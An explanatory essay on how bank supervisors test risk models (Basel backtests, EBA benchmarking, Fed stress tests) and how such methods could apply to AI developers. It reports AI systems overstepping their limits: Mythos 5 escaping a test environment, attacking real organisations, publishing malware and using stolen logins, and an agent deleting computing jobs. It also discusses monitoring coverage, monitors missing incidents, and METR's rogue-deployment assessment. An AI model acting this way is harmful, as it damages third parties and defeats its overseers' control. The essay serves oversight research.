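Banks do this kind of counting routinely. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, sets standards that countries then write into their own rules. Its *Application guidance* (2019) describes a backtest for value-at-risk models that needs only two numbers for each trading day, the loss figure from the bank's model and the bank's actual profit or loss. A day with a loss above the model's figure is an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. A correct 99 percent figure, which losses exceed on 1 percent of days, should produce two or three exceptions.

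A bank with zero to four exceptions is in the green zone, and the supervisor takes no action. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the supervisor asks for an explanation and normally requires more capital. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor should automatically raise the capital requirement, investigate, and make the bank start improving its model immediately. In the worst cases, the supervisor can forbid the bank from using the model.

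Under the 2019 text, a bank in the green zone holds capital worth three times its ten-day value-at-risk figure, or $90 million if the figure is $30 million. Five exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.4 and the capital to $102 million, and ten raise them to 4 and $120 million. The Committee meant these increases to roughly offset the error in the bank's figure. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the figure covers only 98 percent of days. If trading results follow a bell curve, the figure has to rise by about 14 percent to cover 99 percent, which is equivalent to adding roughly 0.4 to the multiplier of three.

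A supervisor can run this test without knowing anything about how the model works, whether the bank used 500 days of price history or 10,000 simulated days. But the count doesn't show what went wrong. An overseas office may have reported its holdings incorrectly, the model may treat some investments too crudely, markets may have changed suddenly, or the bank may have been unlucky. The Committee therefore wants banks to document and explain every exception. In the yellow zone, the burden is on the bank to show that its model is sound.

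### How often the backtest is wrong

The Committee calculated how often a model of a given quality would land in each zone, assuming that exceptions are independent of each other.

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
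| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11 percent of the time by chance. A model that covers only 98 percent of days produces twice as many exceptions as it should, but still stays in the green zone about 44 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for a green result is therefore 0.44 ÷ 0.89, or about a half, so a green result only halves the odds that a model has this fault. For a model that covers 95 percent of days, the ratio is below 0.01, so a green result reduces the odds of that fault to less than a hundredth of what they were.

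The faults the test tends to miss are fairly small. Assuming a bell curve, a bank whose $10 million figure covers 98 percent of days should have reported about $11.4 million, and one whose figure covers 95 percent should have reported about $14.1 million. The Committee has a yellow zone because no single cut-off would give low rates of both kinds of error.

More data would help. Over four years, or 1,000 trading days, a cut-off at 15 exceptions would wrongly flag about 8 percent of correct models and miss about 10 percent of models with only 98 percent coverage. But a bank changes its models and holdings, so by the end of the four years it might no longer use the model being tested.

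The supervisor also has to decide what counts as a loss. If a bank loses $11 million on its holdings and earns $2 million in fees on the same day, its net loss of $9 million isn't an exception to a $10 million figure, even though the holdings alone lost more than that. The Committee urges banks to run the test twice, once with actual results and once with the results the previous evening's holdings would have produced if nobody had traded.

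The zones also don't depend on the size of an exception. A loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $500 million each count once, though the Committee tells supervisors to worry more about the larger one. Exceptions are not always independent. In a market crisis, a bank can have ten exceptions in a few weeks for a single reason, and the Committee allows supervisors to be lenient about this only in extraordinary circumstances.

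### What happened at banks

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations of exceptions at large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct model should average 0.63 exceptions. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The crisis figure is about six a year, enough to put an average bank in the yellow zone. A supervisor who looked only at the average for the whole period, 0.54, would have missed this and thought the models slightly cautious.

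Much of this could have been honest input error, if the models still relied on prices from the calm years before the crisis. To test whether banks were also deliberately understating their risk, Begley and colleagues examined each bank's equity capital. A riskier bank should report a higher value-at-risk, but it should still lose more than that amount on only 1 day in 100. So if exceptions become more frequent when a bank is short of capital, something is wrong with its figures. They found that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the average number. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

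A bank short of capital has a motive to understate its risk because a low figure saves capital immediately, while the penalty comes later, if at all. Begley and colleagues compared banks just on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones to try to rule out the possibility that weak banks' risk models simply got worse as their finances did. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, whereas a bank in the yellow zone has already incurred much of the penalty for being there. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. The quality of a model is unlikely to change so sharply at a line that regulators drew. Reported figures also responded less to past market volatility when capital was short, which suggests that banks used their freedom over volatility settings. This evidence doesn't show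 that any particular banker lowered a figure, but it fits deliberate understatement better than bad luck.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) makes a more direct comparison for ordinary loans. From 2007, German banks could set the capital they held against a loan using their own estimates of how likely the borrower was to default. Supervisors had to approve the models, and did so one group of loans at a time. For some years, then, two banks could lend to the same firm and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, but only one bank's estimate determined the capital it held.

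For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they determined capital. This reduced the capital requirement for a typical firm by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Yet the loans under the new approach tended to have higher losses. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the lenders knew about the risk missing from their official estimates. Behn and colleagues calculated that replacing the estimates with actual default rates would have added €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, to the capital required for these loans. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

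The gap was largest where banks had most to gain from it, which again suggests that they shaded their estimates. But when an existing loan moved to the new approach, its estimate didn't change significantly. In 2010, estimates for loans made after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made just before it. Behn and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A bank can underestimate defaults in this way without altering any single estimate, for example by lending more to borrowers whose risk its model underestimates. In that case, the error is partly in the structure of the model. Some banks had more than 100 of these models. Supervisors had examined and approved them, but the comparison with actual defaults exposed the problem.

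An ordinary backtest would have shown that the German estimates were too low, but not that shading was a likely reason. To show that, Behn and colleagues needed cases where the same estimate brought different rewards. A supervisor of AI developers could look for something similar, such as risk estimates that become more favourable just before a planned release. But with a handful of developers and a few releases a year, it would take a long time to find a pattern as clear as the one in Germany.

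### What a supervisor can count at an AI developer

Supervisors cannot backtest an estimate of catastrophic risk because, by the 3/n rule, a few years without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk thousands of times higher than the developer reports. But safety cases also depend on more ordinary claims: that test environments are sealed, that safeguards are switched on, that monitoring detects bad behaviour, and that capabilities are growing about as fast as the developer expects. These claims can fail without a disaster, and often enough for supervisors to count the failures.

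Suppose a developer says no more than 1 in 1,000 of its sealed test environments can reach the internet, and a supervisor checks 2,000 of them. If the claim is correct, the supervisor should expect about two failures at most. A supervisor that rejects the claim at six or more failures will reject a correct claim about 2 percent of the time and miss a failure rate five times the claimed limit about 7 percent of the time. These error rates are lower than the bank test's, and the supervisor can achieve them without understanding the AI system.

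No supervisor ran such checks on Anthropic in 2026, but the company's own disclosures show how several of its claims turned out. The clearest failure involved classifiers that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's AI systems and rate their answers. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated some 133 million exchanges there. Anthropic's February 2026 report did not consider whether these platforms posed a risk, so the company had overlooked a risk as well as failed to apply a safeguard. In August it raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

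Anthropic then used one of its AI systems to read every message people sent during the gap. The system flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A supervisor who counted only cases of misuse would have passed Anthropic and missed the fault, which a check on whether the classifiers were running would have found on the first day.

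The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The missing flags could have been a warning. If the classifiers normally flag, say, 1 exchange in 100,000, then 133 million exchanges should produce about 1,300 flags, and a record with none means something is broken. The Basel test has no such check for too few exceptions, which is why banks could average 0.09 exceptions a quarter before the crisis and stay in the green zone.

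### The search for escaped tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its AI systems had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Claude had been told that it was offline, and it attacked the computers of real organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

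The count of three was too low. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while it was gathering transcripts for METR to investigate. The July review had missed that transcript because the automated search that selected transcripts to scan left out a group of tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

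The claim that the tests were sealed was wrong, and so was the first count of failures. Both are mainly execution errors. The fourth incident dated from January and went unnoticed for about seven months, compared with three months for the earliest of the others. Rep. Casar's office pointed out that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and saw no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

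Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite strong contrary evidence. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Under the Basel rule, a bank in the yellow zone can avoid a penalty by explaining its exceptions. Supervisors should be slow to accept a developer's first explanation, since Anthropic withdrew its own within months.

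The revised account is relevant to the factor in the August risk model for how much harm known misalignment would do if nothing intervened. Anthropic still sees no further aim behind the behaviour, but it said that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences can be, and that it had no warning of misalignment this serious from its pre-release testing.

### Whether monitoring would have caught them

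Anthropic also ran its monitoring tools on the transcripts to see which would have raised an alarm. The classifiers that guard one of its released systems would have blocked all three of the original incidents. A filter on risky actions in its programming tool would have blocked two. New monitors that read an AI system's written reasoning missed the worst incident because Mythos 5 had concluded that nothing was real, and the monitor accepted this. Other new monitors, which stop escapes as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had built them with such escapes in mind. A value-at-risk model would also do well if the bank tested it on the price history used to build it. The next incident of a different kind will be a better test of these monitors.

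According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's monitor read only 0.2 percent of the category of traffic where the incidents that contributed to the new misalignment rating happened. The chance that it read any part of an incident depends on how the company drew the sample. If Anthropic sampled whole runs, the monitor had about a 1.2 percent chance of reading at least one of the six runs behind the first three incidents. If it sampled single exchanges, the monitor had about an 86 percent chance of reading at least one exchange from a run of 1,000, though one exchange on its own might look harmless. A supervisor would need to know which method Anthropic used to estimate how many incidents the monitoring should have missed.

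When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August, it cited recent disclosures about its AI systems' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, including an incident during UK government testing. The Next Web reported that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", that it raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, and that senior people had argued on both sides. Anthropic had not said how many incidents, or of what kind, would change its rating, whereas a bank knows in advance that its fifth exception will normally raise its capital requirement. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Anthropic's change was too large, too small or too late.

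A forecast of how fast capabilities will grow is easier to state in advance. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recounts a METR study inside Anthropic which found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Anthropic's own estimate six weeks earlier was at least 1.5. METR's range runs from about 1.3 to 3, so the result only just contradicts Greenblatt's forecast and is consistent with Anthropic's. To hold a developer to such a forecast, a supervisor would need a more precise measurement and prior agreement on what to measure.

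### Near misses

The incidents at Anthropic were serious but far from catastrophic. They can still be used to judge a model of catastrophic risk if a catastrophe would need several things to go wrong together, such as an open connection, a reckless AI system and a monitor that detects nothing. Each incident then tests some of those conditions, and incidents are far more common than catastrophes.

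Anthropic fairly objects that these tests ran without the safeguards it puts on released systems, and that Claude was instructed to carry out a cyberattack, which ordinary users seldom ask for. The frequency of incidents in the tests therefore can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs in normal use.

These incidents were comparatively easy to find, since Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. The company worries most about misalignment in a system that does try to hide its actions, and such a system might leave no evidence in the transcripts. If monitoring misses open misbehaviour for months, it would presumably do worse against hidden misbehaviour, so the misses are real evidence against the risk model. But if monitoring had caught all four incidents immediately, that would have been little evidence for Claim 1, that the AI systems are unlikely to have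 strong covert capabilities.

It can also be hard to tell whether a safeguard or luck prevented harm in a near miss. In one incident, an internal research system worked out that its target was real and stopped its attack. When Anthropic re-ran the system from the moment it had backed away, it stopped again only about 5.5 percent of the time. A supervisor who had read only the transcript might have counted the incident in the system's favour. AI developers can often replay an incident, whereas banks can't replay the autumn of 2008 to see how often they would have survived it, so a supervisor could ask an AI developer for the replays along with the record.

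### The firm that looks harder

The number of incidents a firm reports is the number that happened multiplied by the share it found. Suppose one developer has ten incidents and finds 20 percent of them, while another has five and finds 80 percent. The first reports two and the second reports four, so the safer and more careful firm looks twice as bad. If a supervisor punishes firms for high counts, the easiest way for a firm to lower its count is to search less. Banks don't have this option, because their accountants record profits and losses however the supervisor uses them, but an AI developer decides which transcripts to keep and which to search.

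The objection also applies to comparisons over time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes more thorough monitoring the company introduced after the July incidents, so a higher count next year might reflect only better detection.

Dividing the count by the size of the search doesn't solve the problem. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. All four incidents involved seven transcripts out of 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate appears to have fallen by a factor of almost 3,000 even though the number of incidents rose. This is because most of the added transcripts came from work in which an escape was never likely. The smaller denominator is also easy to misread. Mowshowitz took the 141,006 to be runs in which the system had open internet access, but Anthropic was counting runs in which it could have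 had access. The Basel Committee avoids such arguments by fixing the denominator at a year of trading days, and an AI supervisor would have to fix one too.

It would also help to know how reliably a search finds incidents. The large scan found all four known incidents again. A scan with less than about a 47 percent chance of catching each one independently would find all four less than 5 percent of the time, so the scan's detection rate for incidents like these is probably higher than 47 percent. But Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the scan, and all of them came from tests by the same partner, so the result is closer to one independent test of the scan than to four.

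Tracking how each problem came to light gets around the objection better. Anthropic found the first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed something similar, and the fourth because it was preparing files for an outside investigator. The Next Web reported that an outside tip alerted the company to contractors who had obtained unauthorised access to its AI systems. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Routine monitoring found none of these problems. A developer that looked harder would report more incidents, but it would also find a larger share of them itself, before an outsider found them or the damage became apparent, and a supervisor could give it credit for that.

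## Giving several firms the same case

Backtests need outcomes, which accumulate slowly, and the most extreme losses hardly ever occur. A supervisor can learn something sooner by giving several firms the same hypothetical case and comparing their models' risk estimates. Suppose one bank reports a value-at-risk of $10 million and another reports $15 million. The second bank may hold riskier investments, or its model may be more cautious, and the two figures don't show which. If both banks calculate the figure for the same imaginary list of shares and bonds, any difference must come from the models or from how each bank read the list.

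The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, has run exercises of this kind for years. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks from 13 countries, representing every EU banking group with an approved model for trading losses. The EBA specified 105 instruments, most of them simple, and combined them into 168 portfolios. Each bank entered the positions in its own systems on 30 January 2025 and did not change them afterwards.

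A week later, the banks valued each instrument. This step checked whether they had understood the case, because two banks that put very different prices on a simple contract have probably entered different contracts. National supervisors looked into prices that were far from the others and could ask a bank to try again. In June the banks ran their risk models on the portfolios for two weeks, and the EBA averaged each bank's results. It treated a figure as an outlier if it was at least two standard deviations from the median, with the top and bottom 5 percent excluded when calculating the standard deviation. Supervisors then asked the outlying banks to explain or correct their figures.

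Differences in how firms read the instructions can easily be mistaken for differences between their models. In 2024 the banks' prices for currency contracts had a dispersion of 19 percent on the EBA's measure. The EBA clarified how to enter one type of contract, and a year later the figure was 3 percent. The Basel Committee's *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical portfolio exercise* (2014) describes a portfolio for which the answers fell into two clusters, apparently because banks disagreed about how many exchanges of principal the instructions required.

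### How far the banks disagreed

The EBA measures dispersion by comparing the bank a quarter of the way up the ranking with the bank three-quarters of the way up:

D = (Q75 − Q25) ÷ (Q75 + Q25)

Q25 and Q75 are the figures those two banks report. If D is 14 percent, the higher figure is about 1.3 times the lower one.

| Risk measure | What it estimates | Average D, 2025 | Q75 ÷ Q25 at that D |
|---|---|---|---|
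| Value-at-risk | Ten-day loss, from recent prices | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed value-at-risk | The same, from a year of market stress | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge | One-year loss from defaults and downgrades, at the 99.9 percent level | 43% | 2.5 |

Backtesting the incremental risk charge would be hopeless, because a correct model should produce one exception in a thousand years. A supervisor can get some evidence about the charge within months by giving banks the same case, and that evidence shows that banks disagree about the charge more than about anything else.

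Sometimes the comparison also suggests why the results differ. The rules let banks choose which stressful year to use, and banks choose one that suits their real holdings. Among the 22 banks that used 2008–2009, the dispersion of stressed value-at-risk for shares was 18 percent, against 32 percent for all banks, so much of the disagreement came from the choice of year.

Earlier exercises found wider gaps. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gave 17 banks in nine countries a set of portfolios that included complex products. For the largest portfolio, the required capital ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, even with the supervisors' multipliers set to the same value. Without the complex products, the range was €8.0 million to €18.5 million. When the Committee recalculated value-at-risk using the same length of price history and the same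 method of scaling and reading off the result, about a third of the variation disappeared. The rest came from how banks calculated the gains and losses each portfolio would have made in the past.

The Committee also found that a safeguard can have the same problem it is meant to contain. For some complex credit products, the rules set a minimum for a bank's modelled capital. The calculation of this minimum varied more between banks than the model results did, because it also relied on the banks' own estimates.

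An outlying figure alone is weak evidence of a fault. In the 2014 exercise, nearly all 41 banks had at least one outlying figure, and the Basel Committee could seldom tell whether a figure was a mistake. Supervisors followed up the EBA's 2025 results at 39 banks. They found no deviation from the benchmark at 25 and judged the deviations at another 12 justified, often because the bank used a different method or because the test portfolios did not resemble its real holdings. That left one unjustified underestimate and one unjustified overestimate, and the supervisors gave both low priority. The models may have been as sound as these findings suggest, but the supervisors had a reason to accept the banks' explanations because they had approved the models themselves.

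### Different banks, same borrower

Real loans can also serve as the shared case. In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and since 2009 federal agencies have collected the largest lenders' estimates of the chance that the borrower will default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates that 15 banks gave for the same loans in the same quarters from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median for the loan, and another's were 69 percent above it.

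Low estimates were more common at banks with little capital, which had the most to gain from them. If a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower. A typical estimate at the time was 0.7 percent.

Plosser and Santos tested several innocent explanations, but shading fits the pattern they found better. The link appeared even when they compared each bank with itself over time, which counts against the idea that weak banks are simply run by people who worry less about risk. Poor modelling is also an unlikely explanation, because it should produce errors in both directions. The link was even stronger among banks that had arranged a new loan themselves and so had less choice about joining it, which suggests that weak banks weren't just choosing loans they happened to think were safe. It was also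 stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

Behn and colleagues needed actual defaults to show that the German banks' estimates were too low. Plosser and Santos could find a suspicious pattern without waiting for defaults, but they could show only that some banks' estimates were low relative to other banks'. They note that their comparison does not measure how well any bank predicts defaults.

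Disagreement isn't always a sign that firms are shading their estimates, either. An earlier Federal Reserve study of nine banks found large differences in default estimates, but only a few banks were consistently on one side of the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, found that borrowers pay higher interest on loans when the lenders' models disagree about them, even after allowing for the known risks. Lenders seem to treat disagreement as a sign that the loan itself is hard to judge.

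### Errors that every firm makes

On a logarithmic scale, each firm's estimate is the sum of three parts:

estimate = truth + shared error + own error

A shared-case exercise can show that firms' estimates are inconsistent, but not that they are right. When a supervisor subtracts one firm's estimate from another's, the true value and any error the firms share cancel out. Only the difference between the firms' own errors is left, however many firms take part.

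Bank data suggest that this problem arises in practice. The average dispersion of banks' value-at-risk estimates was 27 percent in the EBA's 2021 exercise, after the pandemic unsettled markets, and 14 percent in 2025. The EBA attributes the high figure to volatile markets rather than worse models, and the recent fall partly to calmer markets. But calm markets also lower every bank's estimates, since 57 percent of the banks use only the minimum one year of price history. The estimates may therefore agree most closely just before a crisis, when they are all too low. In 2006, before the surge in exceptions that Begley and colleagues found, a shared-case exercise might well have shown close agreement among the banks.

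Comparing firms with the median can even count against the more accurate ones. Suppose that the true value-at-risk of a portfolio is $15 million, and that seven banks report about $10 million and two report $15 million. The supervisor will ask the two accurate banks to explain their figures because they are far from the median.

Such questioning also encourages a bank far from the median to move closer to the others, so that it doesn't have to spend time defending its model. Plosser and Santos compare the danger to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, whose winners are the people who guess what everyone else will find beautiful. A bank in this position reports what it expects other banks to report. Over time the errors specific to each firm shrink, and the falling dispersion looks like progress even though the shared error remains. Banks with similar models may also try to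 sell the same investments at the same moment, which can turn a market downturn into a crisis.

Supervisors know about both problems. The Basel Committee said some diversity in models is desirable for financial stability, and it did not try to judge which banks' modelling choices were correct or how much variation was acceptable. The EBA uses the results to decide where supervisors should look more closely, and its 2025 results show that a bank can deviate from the benchmark without having to change its model. This is a reasonable use of the exercise, but banks still face pressure to conform. The Committee's response to its findings included plans to narrow the range of choices open to banks.

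A supervisor can look for shared errors by also comparing estimates with outcomes. The EBA did this in its 2019 exercise on ordinary loans and found that estimates were generally cautious for the types of loan that default fairly often. For loans that rarely default, it compared banks' estimates for the borrowers they had in common. The supervisor therefore has to rely on agreement between banks where defaults are too rare to reveal an error that all the banks make.

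### What AI developers have tried

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available AI systems for misaligned behaviour. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Anthropic's tests on four OpenAI systems and two Claude systems. In these tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as the Claude systems or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on the same two Claude systems and published its results on the day Anthropic did.

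Within each half of the exchange, the systems faced broadly the same tests, and both companies relaxed some external filters that would have interfered. Other conditions differed. Anthropic couldn't use tests that require a system's private reasoning, and it had more experience with its own systems. A version of Claude conducted many of the conversations, and Claude also scored them, usually without being told which system it was scoring.

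Even identical tests were not equally hard for both firms' systems. In one test, people had worked out a series of messages that got OpenAI's systems to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those messages to Claude. The Claude systems did very well, which OpenAI had expected because the attacks were designed against its own systems. Attacks designed against Claude might have given a different ranking.

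The bank exercises compare different risk models on the same portfolio. Here the companies kept the tests the same and varied the AI system, so the results are little help in judging either company's risk model. Neither company was asked how dangerous it thought a given system was, and OpenAI stated that it was not estimating how likely the behaviour was in the real world. The exchange could still reveal an input error if an outside test found bad behaviour that the developer's own tests had missed.

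METR covered more companies in a pilot assessment from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal AI systems, including the systems' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

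METR assessed all four companies over the same period and asked the same question about each, but their AI systems and safeguards differed. METR also made the judgement itself instead of comparing the companies' judgements of one case. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and any of them could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. The EBA's exercise, by contrast, depends on including every bank with an approved model and telling supervisors which banks are outliers. If a company with unusually weak safeguards leaves unnoticed, the remaining companies will make the industry look more uniform than it is. But the four companies might not have taken part in METR's pilot on stricter terms.

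### A shared case for risk models

In a closer equivalent of the bank exercise, a regulator would give several developers the same dossier about a hypothetical AI system and ask each to rate the danger using its own risk model. The design below is a proposal and does not describe existing practice.

The dossier would need to contain what a developer normally knows before a release: how it trained the system, the results of capability and alignment tests, sample transcripts, past incidents, the share of activity that monitoring covers, and who will have access. Before asking for ratings, the supervisor would ask the firms factual questions about the dossier, such as how many of the tests ran with internet access. The answers would show whether the firms had all read the case the same way, as the starting prices did for the banks.

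The supervisor would also have to define the harm and ask for a range of probabilities, because one company's "low" may be another's "very low" and the companies don't all organise risk in the same way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most developers, while NVIDIA and Cohere emphasised risks in particular fields of use.

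If the supervisor asked only for the final figure, and not for the separate factors behind it, it could miss large disagreements between developers. Suppose one developer thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that the system is dangerously misaligned and a 40 percent chance that safeguards would fail against it. Another thinks the chances are 4 percent and 1 percent. Both arrive at 0.04 percent, although they disagree by a factor of 40 about each step.

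The supervisor could learn more from the exercise by changing one fact in the dossier. In one version monitoring might cover 90 percent of the system's activity, and in another 0.2 percent. If a developer's rating hardly differs between the two, its model probably gives monitoring too little weight, or its staff didn't notice the change. The comparison could also expose some shared errors, because the supervisor knows which version should be riskier even without knowing the true risk of either. If no developer gives the version with less monitoring a higher risk rating, they have all missed something. An error that raises or lowers every rating by the same proportion would still go undetected.

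The small number of developers makes comparison difficult. In the 2025 bank exercise, only four banks supplied starting prices for a group of specialised credit instruments. The EBA published no value-at-risk results for those portfolios because there were too few submissions to produce meaningful statistics or keep the banks anonymous. METR's pilot also had four companies. Having developers rate more dossiers would help. If four developers rate 20 dossiers and only chance decides who gives the lowest rating, each should be lowest about five times. A particular developer would have about a 1.4 percent chance of being lowest ten or more times, so that result would be worth investigating.

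A hypothetical case might also fail to reveal when developers deliberately understate their own risks. A bank's risk model is largely software, so it treats an imaginary portfolio much like a real one. But a developer's risk model depends on the judgement of its staff, who could be strict about an imaginary system and lenient about their own as its release date approaches. Plosser and Santos avoided this problem because the loans they studied were real and the estimates mattered to the banks. AI developers could similarly rate one another's actual safety cases with the names removed, so that a supervisor could compare a company's rating of its own system with its rivals' ratings. But the companies would be reluctant to share the evidence, could probably guess whose system it was, and would have a commercial reason to rate their rivals harshly.

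The most serious obstacle is how much the developers have in common. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers still move between the leading companies and read the same papers. After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI reported that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its research agenda, and that the weaknesses they found were generally in areas OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI welcomed this as confirmation of its priorities, but it could equally mean that both companies look for problems in the same places.

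If n equally reliable firms make errors with a correlation of r, averaging their estimates is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between developers' ratings were 0.8, a figure invented for illustration, four ratings would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and so would 43. If every developer assumes that an AI system can't hide its abilities from the people testing it, a unanimous rating of "low" provides little more evidence than a single developer's. The supervisor could give the same dossier to people with other backgrounds, such as nuclear safety engineers or insurers. They would be less likely to share the developers' assumptions, but they would also know less about AI systems, which would cause some of their disagreement.

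## Running the supervisor's own model and scenarios

A supervisor can build its own risk model, called a challenger model, to depend less on assumptions that firms share. It compares the model's result with the firm's and asks the firm to explain any large difference. It can do this without understanding how the firm reached its figure. But several supervisors' models have also been wrong.

The best-known example is the US Federal Reserve's stress test of large banks, which calculates what each bank would lose in a stated bad scenario. The first test took place in 2009, when investors no longer believed banks' accounts of their mortgage losses. Michael Barr, then at the US Treasury and now a Federal Reserve governor, writes in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that regulators tested 19 institutions and told 10 to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine of the 10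 found private money within six months. In that first test, supervisors reviewed the banks' own data and modelling assumptions. The Federal Reserve later began to project most losses with models its own staff develop and run.

### From scenario to capital requirement

The test starts with a hypothetical scenario. In 2026 it was a severe global recession in which unemployment rose to 10 percent, while share prices fell by 58 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and house prices by 30 percent. Peak unemployment in the scenario must always reach at least 10 percent, however healthy the economy is, because borrowers look safest just before a downturn.

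Each bank then reports detailed data on its loans and investments. If data are missing or wrong, the Federal Reserve can assign a pessimistic value, such as a loss rate at the 90th percentile, so a bank can't improve its result by leaving gaps. Staff also use extra data from a few banks only if they can collect the same data from every bank with a material exposure, according to the version of the Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* in force in August 2026. Without this rule, banks would volunteer only the data that made them look safer.

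The Federal Reserve runs every bank's data and the scenario through the same models, so two banks with identical loans get identical projected losses. In *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), the projected loss rate was 1.5 percent on ordinary US mortgages and 17.1 percent on credit cards. Banks' projected loss rates across all their loans ranged from 0.7 percent at Charles Schwab to 20.7 percent at Synchrony, a credit card lender.

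The 2026 test projected losses of $708 billion across 32 banks over nine quarters. Their combined capital ratio, which is core capital divided by risk-weighted assets, would fall from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent. The lowest projected ratio for any bank was 6.7 percent, above the regulatory minimum of 4.5 percent.

The last step turns a bank's result into a capital requirement:

buffer = projected fall in capital ratio + one year of planned dividends

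The buffer can't be lower than 2.5 percent. Suppose a bank's ratio falls from 12 to 9 percent in the test, and its planned dividends are worth another 0.5 percent. Its buffer is then 3.5 percent, which it must hold on top of the 4.5 percent minimum and any other requirements.

The challenger relies partly on the banks' own figures. To project trading losses, the Federal Reserve uses estimates from the banks' models of how much their positions would lose when prices move. Banks with large trading or custody businesses also estimate what they would lose if their biggest counterparty suddenly defaulted. These trading and counterparty losses made up only 5 percent of the 2026 total, but about a third of State Street's projected losses and provisions. If a bank's trading model understates its risk, part of the error passes into the supervisor's result. The Federal Reserve tries to catch this by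 examining and benchmarking the banks' figures. A separate unit, advised by outside academics, validates the Federal Reserve's own models.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

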